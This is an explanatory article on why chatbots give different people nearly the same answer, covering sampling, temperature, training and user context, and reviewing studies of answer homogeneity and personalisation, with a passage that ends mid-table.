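# Why chatbots give different people nearly the same answer, and what personalised answers would require

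## How a chatbot produces an answer, and where the user can enter it

Suppose two people ask the same chatbot, "What should I cook tonight?" One lives alone, has three eggs and half an onion, and wants to eat in twenty minutes. The other is cooking for four people, one of them vegan, and likes spending an hour at the stove. A friend who knew them both would suggest different recipes, but the chatbot will tend to give them nearly the same suggestion unless the text it receives includes something that distinguishes them.

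General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that continue a text. People ask them many questions like the one about dinner, where a good answer depends on who is asking, such as what to read next, how to word an awkward message, or whether to take a job. The way a model gets from a question to an answer helps explain why the replies are so alike and what it would take to fit them to the person.

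### From context to answer

A language model handles text in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Its context is all the text it reads before it answers, including the question, any earlier conversation, and any instructions the company behind the chatbot has placed in front. From the context, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Producing a recipe takes a few hundred draws. This process is called sampling, and Cohere's *Temperature* explains to the company's customers that it is why the same prompt may yield a different output each time.

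The weights determine the probabilities the model computes from a given context. They are numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that the developer sets during training. All users of a given model share the same weights, and chatting does not change them, even when a user tells the chatbot something personal, such as a nut allergy.

A line of notation makes the rest easier to state. Let x be the question, c the per-user context (the part of the context that differs between users) and y the complete answer. Then

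y ~ P(y | x, c)

which reads: the answer y is a random draw from a probability distribution over possible answers, given the question and the per-user context. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

P(y | x, c) = P(y₁ | x, c) × P(y₂ | x, c, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) × …

The weights are the same for everyone, and so are the company's standard instructions, so both belong to P itself.

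Now let c be empty. The distribution becomes P(y | x), which has no term for the person asking. Both cooks typed the same x, so the chatbot draws both answers from the same distribution. The cooks may still get different dishes, just as two people rolling the same die may get different numbers, but the difference has nothing to do with either of them. A model's default answer is the one it gives when the context contains no information about who is asking.

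Recent models complicate the picture a little, because they write out some reasoning before they reply. In Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, this "thinking" is always on. The model then makes two draws, a stretch of reasoning z and after it an answer, and the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led there:

P(y | x, c) = Σ P(z | x, c) × P(y | x, c, z), summed over z

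The reasoning also depends on x and c. It can produce a guess about the cook or a decision to ask, but it cannot supply a fact that is in neither x nor c. If the model looks something up with a tool, the text the tool returns becomes part of the context.

### Temperature

Developers have long had a number for controlling how random the draw is, the temperature. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* gives the standard formula. In the notation used here, if P(w) is the probability of a candidate token w, then at temperature t the software draws instead from

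Pₜ(w) = P(w)^(1/t) ÷ Σ P(v)^(1/t), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

A temperature of t = 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that values above 1 flatten the distribution, towards the point where every token is equally likely, and values below 1 sharpen it. In theory, the model always picks the most likely token at t = 0. Cohere promises identical output at that setting, but Anthropic's developer reference, as of May 2026, warned that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0.

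Suppose that a single token settles which dish the chatbot recommends, and that there are only three candidates. With invented probabilities, the formula gives:

| Dish | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creamy pasta | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| Omelette | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Lentil curry | 2% | 10% | 19% |

The omelette suits the cook with three eggs, and the curry suits the household with a vegan. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 makes both of them more likely to get the right dish, and anyone who wanted pasta less likely to. But the chance of each dish rises by exactly the same amount for both users, so the cook is also more likely to get curry, and the household an omelette. No temperature makes curry more likely for one and omelettes more likely for the other, because temperature contains no information about either. Even at an infinite temperature, each gets the right dish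 one time in three. A context that described the two kitchens could in principle make the right dish nearly certain for both.

Raising the temperature can also introduce errors, because the software applies it at every token. Flattening the probabilities for the choice of dish also flattens them for the oven setting. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) traced the loss of accuracy at high temperatures in mathematical reasoning to wrong continuations drawn at sensitive positions in the text. They used a small classifier to estimate the risk at each position and switch between drawing at a high temperature and taking the most likely token. A recipe presumably has sensitive positions too, such as the cooking time for the chicken.

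Raising the temperature does not reliably add much variety either. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), a teaching page, shows three suggestions from one model at each setting for an unconventional cat name. All six suggestions at 0.2 and 0.7 are versions of "Sir Whiskerflame". *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a more formal study, examines how well models reproduce the opinions of demographic groups. When Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, was prompted to answer as a member of such a group, its answers varied too little even at high temperatures. The researchers chose a temperature of 0.9 as a compromise between too little variation and too many invalid responses.

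Variation among answers is most useful to someone who can generate many of them and check each one. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) analyses the case where a model gets several attempts at a question and succeeds if any one of them is right. Even there, mixing several temperatures typically brings only a modest gain over using one temperature tuned to the number of attempts. Someone asking what to cook for dinner usually generates one answer and uses it.

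Developers are losing the ability to set the temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any value other than the default. Google ignores the setting starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error in future generations. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says only that support for such settings differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, but in a developer forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message saying that only the default value of 1 is allowed. Google now recommends that developers who want more consistent output write explicit rules into the model's instructions, which changes the context but not the draw.

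### Where the probabilities come from

Developers set the weights in stages, and the whole process is normally over before any particular user arrives.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each point in an enormous quantity of text. Training adjusts the weights to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Mistral AI's *Temperature* describes the outcome as learning patterns from the text to build a set of possible next tokens. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given the question about dinner, it might continue with more questions, as on a web forum.

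The next stage, which developers call post-training, begins with imitation training. The model learns from examples of good replies, many of them written or selected by people, and becomes more likely to produce similar replies. It also learns the form of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, which is written for developers, Claude models are trained on alternating user and assistant turns.

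In reward training, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a separate reward model that can score any answer. The chatbot's model then writes answers, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. When a program can check the result, as with arithmetic or computer code, the score can come from that check instead.

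### The places where a person can enter

Users can influence the answer most directly through the wording of their question. Asking "What can I cook in twenty minutes with three eggs?" changes x, and so changes the distribution. People also reveal things about themselves unintentionally. Someone who writes "aubergine", for example, is probably not in the United States. But adding details takes effort, and few people describe their household every time they want a recipe.

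The running conversation saves the user some of that effort. If the cook mentioned the vegan guest earlier in the same chat, that message is still in the context when the cook asks about dinner.

Standing instructions last longer. The user writes them once ("I cook for four, one of us is vegan") and the app adds them to every new conversation. With stored memory, the user doesn't have to write any instructions, because the app keeps notes or old chats and adds some of them to the context later. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) give two commercial examples in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, ChatGPT's bank of user memories and Gemini's use of a person's search history. To imitate such products in the laboratory, they tried putting a random past conversation before the question, putting the most relevant past conversation there, and giving the model a short profile of the user.

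An app can add the user's city or country, but this is less informative. A chatbot can use it to infer something about the season and the shops, but not about the eggs.

All of these routes supply text that the model reads, so they change x or c but not P. Space for that text is rarely the obstacle now. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 can take in a million tokens at once, which is enough for several long novels and far more than a description of someone's kitchen would need.

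The last option, and the only one that changes the model itself, is to give the user their own weights or rewards. A developer could train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for one user, or train the model against a reward that reflects that user's judgement instead of the pooled judgement of many people. The distribution would then be P_u(y | x, c), where u is the user, and two people could get different answers even if they asked the same question with empty contexts.

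From here on, personalisation means any change in the answer caused by information about the individual user, and such a change can be useless or harmful. For example, a chatbot that learns its user is Italian and recommends pasta every night has personalised its answers. Answers also vary by chance, so testing for personalisation requires drawing several answers with the same c, measuring how much they vary, and then checking whether a different c shifts the distribution of answers. Counting different answers does not show whether the shift serves the user.

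### The app and the programming interface

How much of c is empty depends on how someone reaches the model. Most people use an app on a phone or in a browser. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send text to the model and receive text back.

An app adds context that the user never typed. Claude's apps, for example, start every conversation with a set of instructions called a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it provides up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. For current models, the company publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. A system prompt need not contain anything about the individual, but the app also adds standing instructions, memory and location if the user has them switched on.

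The API adds none of this by default. Anthropic says its updates to the apps' system prompts do not apply to the API, and a developer who wants a system prompt has to supply one. The API is also stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the developer's program resends the whole conversation each time. Anthropic's *Messages examples* notes that the developer may have written the earlier replies attributed to Claude. A newer option stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers between turns, but the developer has to request it. A request can also identify the end user in a field that Anthropic says it may use to help detect abuse, though it tells developers not to include names or email addresses there.

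A bare question sent through an API comes very close to the case where c is empty, although a developer can write a rich profile into every request, and many products built on an API do something like that. Much research on chatbots relies on such bare questions. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers nearly always run standard benchmark tests this way, one question at a time with no memory of earlier exchanges. When the team had people put the same prompts to the same models from their own logged-in accounts, the spread of answers was markedly different. An experiment that finds near-identical answers through an API is therefore good evidence about the default answer, but weaker evidence about what someone with two years of stored chats will see.

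## What it means for answers to be the same, and how similar they are

People who complain that a chatbot gives everyone the same answer may have noticed any of three things. One model may repeat itself when someone asks the same question again (homogeneity within one model). Models from different companies may give the same answer (homogeneity across models). Or one model's answers may not depend on who is asking, so that two people's answers are as similar as those one person would get by asking twice. Only the last is a failure to personalise, and the best-known experiments measured the other two.

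Whether a model repeats itself, whether it agrees with other models and whether it gives different users the same answer are separate questions. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree, a fruit or a cheese, eight times each. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times, although 83% of the fruit answers across all the models were "apple". These results don't show whether Fable 5 would name a different cheese to someone who had mentioned disliking gouda, because Parikh used no system prompt and started a new conversation each time, so the models had no information about the user.

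### Two chatbots with the same totals

Suppose that many people ask what to cook tonight, all in the same words, and that 80% of the answers they receive are creamy pasta, 10% omelette and 10% lentil curry. Two users picked at random get the same dish with probability

0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66

Two different chatbots could produce those totals. Chatbot A draws every answer at random, with the same probabilities for every user: 0.8 for pasta, 0.1 for an omelette and 0.1 for curry. Chatbot B always gives the same user the same dish, and 80% of its users get pasta, 10% get an omelette and 10% get curry.

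Information theory has a measure that separates them. The entropy of the answers, H(Y), is the uncertainty about which answer will come up, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p = 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.92 bits

The mutual information between the user U and the answer Y is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once we know who is asking:

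I(U; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U)

With chatbot A, knowing the user does not help predict the dish, so H(Y | U) is still 0.92 bits and the mutual information is zero. With chatbot B, you can predict the dish with certainty if you know the user, so H(Y | U) is zero and the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Two users get the same dish | 66% | 66% |
| One user asks twice and gets the same dish | 66% | 100% |
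| Information the answer carries about the user | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

A researcher who only compared answers between users could not tell the two chatbots apart. Asking the same question repeatedly from a single account would show that chatbot B repeats itself more, even though only B tailors its answers to the user. How much a chatbot's answers vary under a fixed context therefore does not show how much it personalises them.

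Sameness across users does limit how much an answer can reveal about the user. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the answers, H(Y), so if nearly everyone got pasta, the answer could carry almost no information about anybody. Three equally common dishes would allow up to 1.58 bits. But applying this limit to a real product requires collecting answers from many real users' accounts, with whatever context those accounts supply.

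Even with mutual information of 0.92 bits, a chatbot's answers may suit nobody. If chatbot B swapped its dishes, so that the cook with three eggs always got curry and the household with a vegan always got an omelette, the mutual information would be the same, because it doesn't depend on which dish suits whom. A more likely failure is stereotyping, as with the chatbot that recommends pasta every night because its user is Italian.

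### How alike the default answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in *Artificial Hivemind* that several later studies build on. They used GPT-4o to search WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for queries that allow many good answers, such as requests for a slogan or a story, and found 26,070. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times per model at a temperature of 1, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

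To compare the answers they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two answers with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

Two vectors pointing the same way score 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

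For each model and question, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same question from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Some wording was identical across models. In product descriptions for a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

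These figures describe default answers. The experiment measured how similar answers were within and across models, but it did not vary the user, so it could not measure the mutual information between user and answer.

### How high is 0.8?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the similarity between answers to unrelated questions is too low a standard for comparison. Any two metaphors about time share a language, a subject and roughly a length, which raises their similarity score even when their ideas differ. The researchers proposed a stricter standard, the similarity between answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

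The researchers applied this standard in two ways to the original answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues gave them. For 50 questions, an algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the researchers compared answers from different groups. By this method, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of them scored above 0.8. For 15 of the questions, Claude Fable 5 sorted the answers by their core idea, working only from the text. By this second method, the median for such pairs was 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8.

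Two answers can therefore score above 0.8 without sharing an idea. Even so, answers do converge to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to add variety, 61% of pairs of answers from one model to the same question still scored above 0.8. That is two to three times the rate Schaeffer and colleagues found for pairs with different ideas.

The two teams also disagree about the most striking example in *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and described the 1,250 answers as forming just two clusters, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 note what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver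 in 13.6%. The shares overlap because many answers offered several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant comparison and a long tail of rare ones, rather than two clusters.

Even with that correction, the answers vary little. Of the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, 85% used a river, so two picked at random would both be rivers about 72% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues also computed the effective number of metaphors, which is how many equally common metaphors would give the same entropy. For these answers it was 1.86, almost the same as for the dishes in the dinner example (1.9).

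Of the twelve topics tested, which included love, travel and the Internet, time had the least varied answers, though, by the similarity measure that Jiang and colleagues used. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The rarer metaphors matter for personalisation too, because a model that sometimes produces them by default could in principle produce them for the people who would like them.

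### Asking for something different

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to preserve diversity in training, partly because most answers were still similar with the sampling method they tried and partly because such methods require users to choose the right setting. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampler's failure is a weak basis for judging other remedies, especially since they found no good evidence that this sampler increases diversity. They also note that Jiang and colleagues never tested a change in training.

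As an alternative, they reworded the request in five ways. One version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different one. All five spread the embeddings out on most of the measures they used. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. It was less clear that the ideas themselves became more varied. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but chance could easily produce a change of that size, and the labelling model could classify fewer of the reworded answers.

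Parikh got a similar result when asking 44 models to name an unusual fruit. They gave 12 different answers, compared with 4 when asked simply for a fruit, but 78% of the responses were durian or rambutan. Asking for originality seems to lead many models to the same answer. A rewording that the provider applied to everyone's prompts would also have the same limitation as a higher temperature, because it would contain no information about the people receiving the answers.

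### Compared with people

None of the results so far shows that models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of human writers might often make the same comparison. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

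Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They selected 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers each, from OpenAssistant2, a collection of chat messages written by volunteers. They had 23 models answer every prompt 50 times and scored the answers with the same embedding model that Jiang and colleagues used.

| Two answers to the same prompt, written by | Average similarity |
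|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because nobody can ask a person the same question 50 times afresh. In that comparison, the models' answers were more alike than the people's by 0.093. But Davey and colleagues argue that the larger gap, between one model and several people, also matters, because people hear from many different humans but often consult the same chatbot.

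The human figure also bears on the dispute about baselines. Unrelated answers score about 0.11 on this measure, and different people's answers to the same prompt score 0.657. So most of the distance between 0.11 and 0.857 seems to come from the shared question, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected. The comparison is rough, because the 0.11 comes from a different set of prompts. The remaining difference is still consistent, appearing in all 13 languages when Davey and colleagues compared one model with several people, and in 12 when they compared different models with different people.

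The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, which could have explained the gap in similarity, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed it on a measure that counts shared four-character strings. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. Models handle Basque poorly, and some of the smallest ones produced incoherent text, which lowers similarity without adding ideas. In general, the better a model translated into a language, the more uniform its answers were relative to people's. All 23 models have openly available weights, so the study does not cover the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

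Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, did test those companies' models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were to write very short stories, to invent slogans for a smartphone, and to think of unusual uses for objects such as a shoe or a key. Each task had between 87 and 109 human contributors. The researchers scored variety with a ratio,

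ρ = (1 − κ_A) ÷ (1 − κ_H)

where κ_A is the average similarity between two of the model's answers, κ_H is the average between two people's answers, and both run from 0 to 1. A model as varied as people would score 1. All nine combinations of model and task fell below that, from 0.18 for GPT-5.4's slogans to 0.67 for Claude's.

For the object uses, they also sorted the answers into ideas instead of using embeddings, so κ became the chance that two answers name the same use, like the 66% in the dinner example. The ratios were then much closer to 1, at 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude and 0.94 for Gemini. But a ratio near 1 can still mean a large difference when matches are rare. If two people named the same use 5% of the time (an invented figure), a ratio of 0.87 would mean that two of GPT-5.4's answers matched about 17% of the time.

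Parikh's one-word answers can also be compared without embeddings, and for 20 of the categories psychologists had already recorded what people say first. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. For trees, 95% of model answers and 31% of human answers were oak. Parikh stresses that this was not a matched experiment. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004, and they were listing as many examples as they could.

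The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. One of the two exceptions was "country", where 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it only twice in 820 answers and their answers were spread over Japan, France and Canada. Judged by matches alone, the students' answers were more uniform here, but they depended heavily on who the students were, since students elsewhere would presumably have named their own countries. The models' answers varied more but had nothing to do with the person asking.

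People's answers are not always more varied than models' answers. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far a few repeated words dominated the responses, and found that people's responses were about as concentrated as the average model's. The researchers suggest that people share some associations with travel destinations. People's answers vary more on some questions than on others, so a result for metaphors or slogans may not hold for dinner or career advice.

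### Newer models

There is some evidence that models from different companies are becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared models from different companies released at around the same time. They measured distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity. For unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 questions from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study could not measure how much a single model repeats itself.

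Parikh's results are less uniform. Later releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave more conventional one-word answers than earlier ones, but several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models gave less conventional ones. When Parikh separated small models from large ones, there was no clear trend across the companies.

### Variety from personas

Adding even an invented user to the context can make a model's answers much more varied. Azad and Baten told the models to write as people with 32 different personality profiles, each a combination of five traits. The ratio of the models' variety to people's rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. For GPT-5.4's slogans, it went from 0.18 to 0.93. But Azad and Baten did not test whether people with a given personality would prefer the slogans written for it.

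Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native speakers of English to write creative metaphors. They then built a persona for each participant from details such as age, sex, ethnicity, education and first language, and had three models write metaphors in the participants' place. The most varied simulated set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 75% as varied as the metaphors people wrote without AI. Every simulated set was less varied than every human one, including the metaphors of people who had received their ideas from an AI.

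The researchers tried to narrow the gap by having the personas of non-native speakers write in their own languages and then translating the results, which helped, but not enough. Raising the temperature also helped up to a point, but beyond that GPT-4o mini became more varied only by writing nonsense. At a temperature of 2, about one word in seven was gibberish. People of the same age, education and first language still think of different metaphors, and a short demographic profile doesn't include what causes those differences. Dong and Yakura compared whole sets of metaphors, so their result doesn't show how closely any one persona's metaphors resembled those of the person it stood for.

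## What real users receive from their own accounts

Experiments with invented users show how a model uses a description of a person, but they can't show how much a chatbot draws on what is in someone's actual account. To find that out, Wang and colleagues had 800 people put the same questions to their own accounts for the API comparison mentioned earlier. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, analyses the same answers in more detail.

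### The field study

In April and May 2025, the researchers recruited 800 people living in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Half used ChatGPT and half used Gemini, and each half consisted of 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 White women and 100 White men. The participants logged in, switched personalisation on, pasted each of 13 fixed questions into a new chat and copied the answers into a survey. A special link made ChatGPT use GPT-4o mini, and the Gemini users had Gemini 2.0 Flash.

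Nine of the questions each asked for five recommendations: cuisines to cook tonight, films, restaurants, dating apps, celebrity haircuts, companies the user might like, college majors, credit cards, and neighbourhoods in California. The other four came from standard benchmarks, two on medicine and two on everyday ethics.

About half of the 1,606 people who began the survey dropped out. Some were reluctant to create or log into an account, so the sample may underrepresent people who are careful about their data. The researchers checked a sample of links to the original chats. Of the chats behind the 32 usable links, 27 contained a proper answer to the right question, and four contained earlier conversation that should not have been there.

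Many of the accounts held little information. Only 238 of the 400 ChatGPT users had any stored memories, and about four in five were on the free plan. But the survey invited ChatGPT users to fill in their standing instructions before starting, if they wanted them for everyday use, so some accounts may have held more information than usual.

### Cuisines and companies

The question about cuisines gave the clearest evidence of sameness. Of 387 usable ChatGPT answers, 378 included both Italian and Mexican. Four people got Ethiopian, three got Chinese and one got Vietnamese. Knowing whether an answer included both Italian and Mexican therefore gives at most 0.16 bits of information about the user. The other three cuisines in each answer could have varied more, but Wang and colleagues still found less variety than people in a separate survey wanted.

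The question about companies produced the opposite result. When the researchers sent it repeatedly through the API at a temperature of 1, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers and Patagonia in 91%. In the answers from people's accounts, Tesla appeared in 35% and Patagonia in 37%. The account answers were more varied than the API answers on all nine recommendation questions, whether Wang and colleagues counted the different items, measured how much the five most common items dominated, or computed the entropy.

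But answers to the medical questions also varied more through real users' accounts than through the API. On one question, each of the four multiple-choice options was given to at least one user, which did not happen through the API. The correct option doesn't depend on who is asking, so the extra variety can't have helped anyone. Some of it may have come from copying mistakes, but it suggests that an account can change an answer without making it more suitable.

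### What the measure of personalisation counts

To measure personalisation, Wang and colleagues found the five commonest recommendations for each question and calculated

personalisation = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) ÷ 5

where p₁ to p₅ are the shares of users who received each of the five. The result is the average proportion of a user's recommendations that fall outside the common five. It is zero if everyone gets the same five items.

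Any departure from the common five raises the score, whatever caused it. Chatbots A and B from the dinner example would both score 20% (1 − 0.8) on the equivalent measure for a single dish, although A had no information about its users.

Chance alone can produce a lot of variety. Mike Sonders, the founder of a company that tracks how AI models present brands, put 12 questions about business software to the free, logged-out version of ChatGPT, 100 times each, using a different internet address every time. He reported in Search Engine Land's *What repeated ChatGPT runs reveal about brand visibility* that a typical answer named about ten brands, but 100 answers to the same question named 44 different brands on average. Only about five of these appeared in at least 80% of the answers. ChatGPT had no memories or standing instructions to use, and only the internet address distinguished one "user"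 from the next.

Location explains some of the variety in the field study. The researchers set aside answers to the restaurant question that named only chains, which left 153 from ChatGPT and 331 from Gemini. Users reported that the restaurants were local in 59% of the ChatGPT answers and 81% of the Gemini ones. Location is useful for choosing a restaurant, but a high score on this question doesn't show that the chatbot has information about what anyone likes to eat.

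The app's standard instructions or different settings could also explain why Tesla's share was 93% through the API but 35% in the app, even if the app used no information about the user.

The answers about dating apps suggest something like this happened. GPT-4o mini never recommended apps for particular groups through the API, but ChatGPT sometimes did, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of at least minimal personalisation. ChatGPT gave 14 of 77 queer users (18%) an app aimed at queer people. It also recommended Grindr, which is mainly for queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. So at least 46 of the 60 were not among the queer users, and they made up at least 14% of everyone else in the sample. ChatGPT was therefore only slightly more likely to suggest such an app to queer users than to other people. A difference between the app and the API that applied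 to all users would explain this pattern at least as well as personalisation.

The scores can't support one of the study's main conclusions, that chatbots generally personalise more than users say they want. Wang and colleagues draw this conclusion because the score was higher than the percentage of people who wanted a personalised answer on five of the seven questions that also appeared in the survey. But an unknown part of each score is due to chance, and the comparison is between a proportion of recommendations and a proportion of people. Low scores are more informative than high ones, since chance, location and differences between versions of the app would tend to add variety, so these objections don't undermine the finding about cuisines.

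A different test in the same paper does allow for chance. The researchers compared how often the chatbots recommended each item to men and to women, computed a distance between the two distributions, then shuffled the gender labels 10,000 times to see how often random groups differed as much. They did the same for race. Most differences were not statistically significant. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods. The cards recommended to women tended to have lower annual fees, and the neighbourhoods lower household incomes, though the gaps were small. Film recommendations hardly differed between the groups.

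This is good evidence that the chatbots made little use of race and gender. The test can't show whether they used details such as a user's nut allergy or dislike of horror films, because it only measures differences between the groups it is given.

### Asking the same account twice

Each person in the field study asked each question only once, so the results can't show whether ChatGPT worked more like chatbot A or chatbot B. If it worked like A, every user would have a 35% chance of seeing Tesla each time they asked. If it worked like B, 35% of users would always see Tesla and the rest never would.

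If everyone had asked twice, in two new chats, and the recommendation varied by chance alone, Tesla would have appeared in both answers for 0.35² ≈ 12% of users, or about 49 in 400. If the recommendation depended only on the account, the figure would have been 35%, or 140 in 400. The true figure would probably lie between these, and the further it was above 12%, the more the recommendation depended on the account.

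A third answer, from the same account with memory and standing instructions switched off, would help to separate their effects from that of location, which the app could still use. Even then, a model might be reacting to the presence of a memory rather than to its content. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) controls for this in an experiment on which news outlets AI agents cite. The researchers gave six models an irrelevant memory about a houseplant, and it made no detectable difference to any of the five outcomes measured. Memories about preferred outlets, a Republican identity or distrust of the media changed the citations.

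### What a name changes

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI researchers, examined whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of their names, and took repeated sampling into account. The researchers generated new answers to the opening messages of real chats, changing only the name in ChatGPT's memory or in the user's standing instructions. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

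One of the messages asked for five projects for "ECE", which ChatGPT took to mean either education or engineering. Suppose it chose between the two at random, with equal probability for every user. In a quarter of all pairs of answers, a woman would get education and a man engineering, which looks like a harmful stereotype. In another quarter it would be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the second rate from the first:

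net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

In this example the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0, as it should be when the name has no effect. With the real ECE message, the name shifted the probabilities, but the difference between the names disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

Across a random sample of English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for each model tested, including GPT-4o mini, the model in the field study. GPT-4o judged the pairs of answers without being told which answer went to whom, and its ratings of gender stereotypes agreed closely with people's. The rates were higher for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2%. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were roughly twice as high when the name was in memory as when it was in standing instructions.

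These figures count only harmful stereotypes, so names may still change answers in other ways. For instance, a model asked to recommend restaurants might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. But the results fit those of the field study, in which race and gender made little difference to most recommendations.

### Why simulated users mislead

Researchers who can't recruit hundreds of account holders often simulate them by telling the model who is asking. Wang and colleagues tried this with their own questions, adding a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black". GPT-4o mini then recommended the film *Black Panther* to 100% of the simulated Black users and 6% of the White ones. It recommended *Little Women* to every simulated woman and no men, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98% of the men and no women. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther*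 to one of the 400 users, 200 of whom were Black.

The added sentence changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers in almost the same way, with the same films for the same groups. Identity cues can therefore make one model's answers differ sharply between users, while two companies' models still give very similar answers to the same user.

The simulation exaggerates the effect because a person who adds such a sentence to a request for a film is asking the model to use it. Real users seldom add one. Their accounts may contain a name, some notes about a work project and a few old chats, and the model has to decide whether any of it is relevant.

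*Black Panther* is an extreme case, but milder cues also lead to conflicting results. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models. Four put a typical name or an explicit statement in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two supplied earlier conversations, written by real people or generated by a model. The questions covered medical and legal advice, salaries, personal conflicts and political writing. The experiment collected three answers to each prompt, for a total of more than ten million responses.

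The researchers then looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and characteristic:

| How the model learned about the user | Combinations with significant differences |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Earlier conversations by real people | 9 of 24 |
| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

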